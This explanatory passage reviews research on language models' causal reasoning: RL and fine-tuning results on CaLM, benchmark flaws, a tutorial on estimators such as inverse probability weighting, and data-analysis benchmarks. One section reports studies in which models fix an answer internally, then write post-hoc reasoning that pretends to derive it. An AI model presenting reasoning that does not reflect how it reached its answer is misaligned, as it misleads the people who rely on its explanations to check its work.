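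### Training models to calculate effects

More training might reduce any mistakes models make in these calculations. For *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) generated training questions from random graphs with 10 variables. The questions covered the ATE and six other quantities, including the effect on the treated and the natural direct and indirect effects. As in CLadder, some stories were ordinary, some had implausible relationships and some used invented words. The model had to give a "yes" or "no" and a number with four decimal places.

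They gave a 14-billion-parameter model a short warm-up on worked solutions, then compared five ways of continuing its training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Two other methods teach it to prefer good solutions to bad ones from a fixed collection. The last two are forms of online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer and its format are right. One of these, GRPO, was the most successful of the five.

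They tested the results on CaLM, the 2024 benchmark from *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, and on altered versions of its questions. One version contained only questions that require back-door adjustment:

| Model | ATE questions | All seven quantities | Adjustment required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model after warm-up | 63.4% | 51.0% | 39.2% |
| – with supervised fine-tuning | 85.2% | 70.2% | 53.9% |
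| – with GRPO | 99.0% | 93.5% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 74.0% | 57.0% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.0% | 55.4% | – |

The last column excludes questions that a model can answer by comparing two stated probabilities, and GRPO's score was only 7 points lower in that column.

The comparison with o3 is less impressive than it looks because the answer key is wrong on at least one question. In a sample question printed by Chen and colleagues, "appearance" is high 43.6% of the time when traffic congestion is low, and 5.1% of the time when it is high. The question is whether, in cases where congestion was low, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. It would have been less likely, so the answer should be "no". The key has "yes" because its formula subtracts the two probabilities in the wrong order.

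A model trained on such questions can learn the answer key's convention, while a model that reads the question correctly gets no credit. This may be why o3 scored 30% on the effect on the treated, compared with 90% for the GRPO model. The gap on ATE questions, 99% against 84%, is probably a better measure of the improvement. Some other low scores may also reflect the required format. Qwen3-235B, for example, got 0.4% of the ATE questions right, far below the much smaller 14B model before any extra training.

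### Whether the training carries over

Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 reword the test questions. The two reinforcement learning methods averaged 85.7% on the reworded questions, down from 92.8%. When the questions no longer named the quantity to calculate, they lost 3.2 points on average, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions lost 30.7. The supervised model seems to have relied on the name to choose a formula.

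In another version, Chen and colleagues removed two necessary facts from each question and told the model to report when information was missing. The GRPO model reported missing information 86.5% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the model after warm-up. This is one of the few direct tests of whether models abstain when they should. But every question in this set was unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. A fair test would mix in answerable questions under the same instructions.

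The test graphs were new, but they came from nearly the same process as the training graphs because Chen and colleagues copied CaLM's method for constructing them. Given the earlier finding that models can master CLadder by learning surface patterns, we need evidence from questions that someone else designed.

In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three other models on the data from Chen and colleagues and tested them on seven causal benchmarks. The models' average scores rose by 1.8, 3.7 and 0.5 points. The gains on CaLM itself were larger, between 4.0 and 6.7 points, but two of the three models got worse on CounterBench. Dai and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these results how well the gains from reinforcement learning would transfer.

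Their own training data led to larger average gains, between 5.2 and 9.7 points. The data covers 18 types of question, written in symbols, code and ordinary language. They also limited how many questions a model could answer with a simpler calculation, such as those where the ATE equals the naive difference. Without this limit, 57.9% of the questions about interventions and counterfactuals had such a shortcut. The variety of forms also mattered, since training on one form improved accuracy by 20.4 points on that form but by 7.6 on the other two.

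Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, tested reinforcement learning on new random graphs with 10 variables. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on questions about association and intervention, but not on counterfactuals. It also reduced errors such as confusing an intervention with an observation. A 3-billion-parameter model gained little, and after training it stopped writing out the calculation. In the main comparison, the supervised models had to answer without showing their reasoning. That could explain much of the difference, because a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned without extra training beat one of the same size trained to answer directly.

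### Written reasoning and the process behind the answer

A model may give a valid derivation without having used it to get its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that a model constructs to justify an answer it had already reached. DoVerifier couldn't detect this because it examines only the formula.

There is evidence that language models sometimes settle on an answer before writing out their reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict some models' answers from their internal activity before the written reasoning began. Changing that activity along the direction used for the prediction also changed the answers, so the early signal helped determine them. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine open models, tested on seven reasoning benchmarks, often settled on an answer internally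 and then kept writing as if they were still working it out.

This is more worrying for some questions than for others. A model can guess a "yes" or "no" before it starts writing, but it would have more trouble guessing an ATE to four decimal places when the calculation adjusts for several variables. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. So if a model can't produce the correct number without writing out the steps, the number is better evidence that it used them.

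An evaluator can also change a step in the model's derivation and have the model continue from there. In the reminder example, we could change the pill's effect from 0.5 to 0.4 and see whether the final answer falls from 0.3 to 0.24. If the answer stays at 0.3, the model may have ignored the derivation, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it, which is what we would want in practice. We would have to read the rest of the reply to tell which.

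Dai and colleagues used a test of this kind on medical, legal and table-reading questions. To pass a question, a model had to give reasoning and an answer that agreed both before and after the change, and the change had to affect at least one of them. Qwen3-4B passed on 31.2% of the medical questions before training on their causal data and 94.6% after. The result suggests that training can make written reasoning more consistent, but the questions did not involve calculating effects.

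The objection matters if we want to rely on the model for other drugs without checking its answers, because we then need to know whether the process that produced the first answer will also work for those drugs. If we only need the effect of one drug, we can check the graph, the formula and the arithmetic, and how the model found them makes no difference if all three are right.

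## Estimating the effect from data

Even when the graph, the formula and the arithmetic are all right, the answer can be far from the truth, because real records cover a limited number of people. Until now, we have treated the 10,000 people in the blood pressure table as the whole population. Suppose they are instead a sample from a much larger population with the same rates, and we want the drug's ATE in that population. We then need to separate three things:

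- The **estimand** is the formula that equals the effect. Here it is the adjustment formula, which uses probabilities in the whole population and comes to −2.0 points.
- An **estimator** is a procedure that turns a dataset into a number.
- An **estimate** is the number that the procedure produces from one dataset.

A second sample would give a different estimate, although the estimand and the estimator would be the same.

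### Four estimators for one estimand

Let n be the number of people in the sample. For person i, X_i is 1 if they take the drug and 0 if they don't, Y_i is 1 if they have a heart attack, and Z_i is their blood pressure group.

**Stratified averaging** copies the adjustment formula, with shares of the sample in place of probabilities:

estimate = Σ_z (n_z / n) · (Ȳ_1z − Ȳ_0z)

Here n_z is the number of people in group z, and Ȳ_1z and Ȳ_0z are the heart attack rates in that group with and without the drug. The table gives −2.0 points, as before. This works well with one confounder, but 25 yes-or-no confounders would create more than 33 million groups, nearly all of them empty.

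**Outcome regression** fits a model m(x, z) that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the confounders. We predict everyone's outcome twice, once with the drug and once without, and average the differences:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i [m(1, Z_i) − m(0, Z_i)]

The model can fill in empty groups using data from similar ones, but the relationship it assumes between the variables can be wrong. A common version assumes the drug has the same effect on everyone and estimates it with a single coefficient. In our table, that coefficient happens to equal the ATE, −2.0. If half the people with normal blood pressure took the drug instead of 10%, the ATE would still be −2.0 but the coefficient would be −1.5, because this regression gives more weight to groups where treatment is more evenly split.

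**Inverse probability weighting** uses a model of the treatment instead of the outcome. The propensity score, e(z), is the probability that a person in group z takes the drug. We weight each person by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they actually got:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i X_i · Y_i / e(Z_i) − (1/n) Σ_i (1 − X_i) · Y_i / (1 − e(Z_i))

In the blood pressure example, people who got the usual treatment for their group have a weight of 1/0.9, and people who got the unusual one have a weight of 10:

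| | People | Weight | Weighted people | Heart attacks | Weighted heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, high blood pressure | 4,500 | 1.11 | 5,000 | 180 | 200 |
| Drug, normal blood pressure | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 5 | 50 |
| No drug, high blood pressure | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 35 | 350 |
| No drug, normal blood pressure | 4,500 | 1.11 | 5,000 | 90 | 100 |

After weighting, the people on the drug represent 10,000 people with 250 heart attacks, a rate of 2.5%. The people not on it represent another 10,000, with 450 heart attacks, a rate of 4.5%. The difference is −2.0 percentage points. Half of each weighted group has high blood pressure, as we would expect in a randomised trial.

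The weights work because they cancel out how often doctors give the drug in each group. A share e(z) of the people in group z take the drug, so the mean of X · Y / e(z) in that group is e(z) · E[Y | X=1, z] / e(z), which equals E[Y | X=1, z]. Averaging this over the groups gives the first half of the adjustment formula, and the same steps for the untreated give the second.

**Doubly robust estimation** starts with the regression's predictions and corrects them with a weighted average of its errors. For the mean outcome if everyone took the drug, the formula is

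(1/n) Σ_i [m(1, Z_i) + X_i · (Y_i − m(1, Z_i)) / e(Z_i)]

We estimate the mean outcome without the drug by replacing m(1, Z_i) with m(0, Z_i), X_i with 1 − X_i, and e(Z_i) with 1 − e(Z_i) in the formula. We then subtract this estimate from the estimated mean outcome with the drug.

Suppose a regression ignores blood pressure and predicts a rate of 3.7% for everyone on the drug. That is 0.3 points too low for people with high blood pressure and 2.7 points too high for the others. After weighting, each group counts for half the population, so the correction is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 2.7 = −1.2 points, and the corrected rate is 2.5%. For people not on the drug, the regression predicts 2.5% and the correction is +2.0 points, so the corrected rate is 4.5%. The estimated effect is 2.5 − 4.5 = −2.0 points, which is correct even though the regression ignored blood pressure.

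If the regression is right and the propensity scores are wrong, the regression's errors average zero within each group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The method therefore works if either of its two models is right. If both ignore blood pressure, the result is the naive difference of +1.2. An unmeasured confounder would also bias the estimates from this method and the other three, because all four compute the same adjustment formula.

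### Overlap and sampling error

Suppose we have records for only 1,000 people, in the same proportions. Of the 500 people with high blood pressure, 450 take the drug and 50 don't. We expect 3.5 heart attacks among those 50. One heart attack more or less changes their rate by 2 percentage points and the estimate of the ATE by 1 percentage point.

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. For stratified averaging, with the sizes of the groups fixed, it is the square root of

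Σ_z P(z)² · [p_1z(1 − p_1z) / n_1z + p_0z(1 − p_0z) / n_0z]

where p_1z and p_0z are the true heart attack rates in group z with and without the drug, and n_1z and n_0z are the numbers of people. With 1,000 people, the standard error is 2.0 points, as large as the effect itself. About one sample in six would give an estimate with the wrong sign, although the formula is correct and the analyst has made no mistake. Ten times as many people would reduce the standard error to 0.6 points, so even the full table only narrows the effect down to somewhere between about −3.3 and −0.7 (a 95% confidence interval).

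A randomised trial with 1,000 people would have a standard error of 1.2 points. Records would have to cover about 3,000 people to be as precise, because few people in them received a treatment decision that was unusual for their blood pressure. The 50 untreated people with high blood pressure account for 80% of the variance (the square of the standard error). Statisticians call this a problem of overlap, the extent to which treated and untreated people share the same characteristics.

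With less overlap, the estimate can be badly misleading. Suppose 99% of people with high blood pressure take the drug and 1% of the others do. A sample of 1,000 would then include only five untreated people with high blood pressure, and the standard error would be about 6 points. In 70% of samples, none of those five would have a heart attack. The estimate would then usually be about +1 point, which would make a beneficial drug look harmful.

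The analyst might not notice how imprecise the estimate is, because they have to calculate the standard error from the same sample. If none of the five people had a heart attack, the sample shows a rate of zero with no variation, so the calculated standard error would be about 0.5 points instead of 6.

If everyone with high blood pressure took the drug, stratified averaging would fail because there would be no untreated people with high blood pressure to compare them with, and weighting would require dividing by zero. A regression would still produce an estimate, but it would depend on the assumption that the drug works for these people as it does for the others. To avoid this assumption, analysts can restrict the study to people who might have received either treatment, but that changes the estimand. They can also cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces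 bias.

### Simulated data, with and without code

A test that gives a model a dataset instead of a few probabilities also needs a correct answer for marking. One way to get that answer is to generate the data from a known causal model, as *CausalDS* does. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method for most of its benchmark, CausalPitfalls. It has 15 types of problem, each with five simulated datasets and five versions of the question. Ten models answered the questions twice, once directly from the raw data and once by writing code and interpreting its output.

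In the problems on Simpson's paradox, a patient's age affects both who gets a drug and who recovers. The drug looks beneficial overall but is harmful within each age group. The data alone couldn't tell a model to adjust for age, as the reversed arrow in the blood pressure example showed. The variable's name can, because a drug doesn't change anyone's age. For full marks, a model had to identify the confounder, describe the effect within the groups and explain that the overall comparison was misleading. The scores, as a percentage of the available marks, were:

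| Model | Directly from the data | With code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 36.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.3% | 47.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 9.1% |
| Average of all ten models | 30.6% | 40.8% |

Code predictably helped the stronger models, since each dataset has more than 500 rows and Du and colleagues capped replies at 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room to count patients without code. Weaker models often wrote code that didn't run. With one chance to fix its code, Mistral 7B raised its average over all 15 types of problem from 7.7% to 17.6%, slightly above its score without code.

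On a different type of problem, estimating the size of an effect, code lowered the models' average score from 43.2% to 35.1%, though o4-mini scored 50.6% with or without it. The datasets contain several confounders mixed with irrelevant variables, so a model has to choose what to adjust for before code can help.

Hints made a large difference too. The easiest version of the Simpson's paradox question names the confounder and asks whether the paradox is present, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all problem types, o4-mini's score with code fell from 56.7% on the easiest versions to 32.8% on the hardest. Without code, it fell from 60.7% to 17.8%. Some of the drop may be due to the marking, since several marking schemes reward a model for reporting uncertainty, which the harder questions don't always ask for.

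GPT-4o marked the answers. Three PhD students in statistics also marked 150 of them, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the available marks. The newest of the ten models date from 2025, so the benefit of code is now a more useful result than the models' scores.

Du and colleagues also tested whether a misleading name could outweigh the data. They simulated 200 people who consumed a drink that either improved or harmed their health, and called the drink "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", which gave four combinations of name and effect. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified HealthPlus as beneficial and UltraSugar as harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the drink as beneficial in all four cases, so its answer depended on neither the name nor the data. Each model was right in two of the four cases.

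Four cases are too few to measure how often this happens. A variable's name can also be reasonable evidence when the data are weak, as they can be even with 1,000 people. But a model that used both the name and the data should have changed its answer when the effect in the data was reversed, and none of the three models did. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that some models depend on familiar variable names.

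### Choosing a research design

To estimate an effect from real study data, a model first has to work out which comparison could reveal it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni et al., 2026) scores this choice separately from the estimate. It has 174 questions about 139 datasets, taken from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. Sawarni and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 each question with a description of the data, the data file and the ability to run Python. The model had to specify its research design, including the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and the exact causal quantity, and then report an estimate and a standard error.

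Four kinds of design cover all but one of the questions. The first is adjustment for measured confounders, which we used for blood pressure. Difference-in-differences compares how outcomes changed over time in places that adopted a policy and places that didn't. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won and narrowly lost an election. The fourth design uses an instrumental variable, which affects the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. An example is the random offer of a drug, which we used to work out the effect on compliers.

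| Design | Questions | Right kind of design | Every detail right | Median error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |
| Adjustment | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| All 174 questions | 174 | 81.0% | 37.9% | 13.5% |

GPT-5.3 got every detail of the design right on 37.9% of the questions, but 83.3% of its estimates were within the reference answer's confidence interval, and only two had the opposite sign. Its performance therefore looks much better when judged by its estimates alone than when judged by its designs.

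Part of this gap comes from strict marking. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, the model described the quantity as an effect on compliers when the correct answer was an effect on cases at the cutoff. This is a mistake, but it doesn't necessarily change the calculation. Ignoring it would raise the share of fully correct designs to at most 54%.

Other mistakes would matter more in a new study. In 42 cases, the model left out control variables that the reference design required. In a question about whether having sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles, the published study used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument. The model instead adjusted for other variables, although the number of sisters a man has could be related to unmeasured characteristics of his family.

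The low score for adjustment comes mostly from 24 questions about the effect of home visits on infants' cognitive scores, in which the model treated the data as a randomised trial and adjusted for none of the 25 background variables. Sawarni and colleagues suggest that the word "assignment" in the question caused the mistake. Another possible cause is that the model's training data described the original study, the Infant Health and Development Program, which did randomise families. Researchers often use a version of these data with part of the treated group removed to create confounding. The median error on adjustment questions was still only 4%, so leaving out the controls probably made little difference to these estimates, though the same mistake in the blood pressure example would give the wrong sign.

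*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests language models on more than 300 questions, some from published research and others from easier textbook examples and simulated scenarios. It scores the choice of method with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses a method that applies or chooses one that doesn't. Averaged over four ways of prompting, GPT-5-mini scored 54.0 on published research, 82.0 on textbook examples and 81.8 on simulated scenarios.

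The model could have memorised famous textbook datasets, but it did equally well on simulated ones that were too new to memorise. Its lower score on published research therefore seems to reflect harder problems. Acharya and colleagues point out that real datasets have more variables, need more cleaning and come from more complicated studies.

Choosing control variables was another weakness. On the published studies, the four OpenAI models with detailed results identified the outcome correctly at least 92% of the time, but the controls only 49% to 55% of the time. Models also tended to use ordinary regression where the study needed another method. Among these four, o3 had the highest F1 score for method choice, at 64.6, while GPT-4o-mini scored 17.9.

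### How reliable the reference answers are

The simulated questions in these benchmarks have known true effects. The answers to the other questions are estimates, which depend on the original sample and the researchers' assumptions. Sawarni and colleagues get their estimates from scripts that reanalyse the data from each study or textbook. They acknowledge that another design could be equally defensible, and that a different but valid choice within the same design could give a different number. Acharya and colleagues use published results, which they reproduced in Python where they could.

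One question in *CauSciBench* comes from a 1993 study by the economist David Card on education and earnings, which used the presence of a nearby college as an instrument for years of education. The reference answer is 0.132 on a logarithmic scale, or a wage increase of about 14% for each extra year of education. The benchmark counts an estimate as accurate if it is within 5% of the reference, so only answers between about 13% and 15% would pass. But the standard error is 0.049, so the data are compatible with anything from about 4% to 26%. A model can therefore pass by reproducing Card's analysis without finding the true effect of education. The estimate may also be biased, because the method assumes that a nearby college affects wages only through education, and places with colleges may have better jobs.

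Sometimes the reference answer contradicts the published one. Du and colleagues gave models a real dataset on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether it showed bias in favour of men. Every model either attributed the gap in success rates to gender or suggested Simpson's paradox. Du and colleagues marked these answers wrong, because women did not apply disproportionately to the more competitive fields and the differences within fields looked like chance. The researchers who published the data in 2015, however, had concluded that gender did contribute to success. The later analysis may well be better, but failing to find clear bias in any one field does not prove there was none. A model could reasonably have answered that the data were inconclusive.

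A smaller problem with simulated data is that even a perfect analysis of a sample won't give exactly the true effect. With 1,000 people in the blood pressure example, a correct analysis would give an estimate within 5% of −2.0 less than one time in twenty. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the model's estimate with that of a fixed estimator run on the same dataset, so both contain the same sampling error.

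Seven models received 100 simulated datasets, and an estimate counted as correct if it was within 50% of the reference. The models produced 426 analyses that ran without errors. Of these, 40 gave an estimate outside that wide range and another 26 gave no usable estimate, so 15.5% failed. With a tolerance of 10%, 27.2% failed. An analysis can therefore run without errors and still be wrong, with no warning to the user.

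Zhang and colleagues also examined how much the choice of design contributes to such failures. Nine models read descriptions of real studies and committed to a design before seeing any data. They then wrote code to analyse a simulated dataset with the same structure as the study. The code recovered both the estimate and its standard error 15.0% of the time. When the models were given the reference design, the rate rose to 51.5%.

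Design was clearly a major obstacle, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates its importance. The reference design came with instructions on units, which cases to include and how to calculate the standard error, and a model without these instructions could fail just by choosing a different convention. Language model agents had also drafted the reference designs, and on the two newest studies only models from the same family as those agents benefited from them. Even with the reference design and its instructions, the models failed almost half the time.

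Asking a second model is an unreliable way to catch such errors. In an early version of the test, models from two companies analysed a regression discontinuity and both returned an estimate of 5.075, while the reference value was 1.428.
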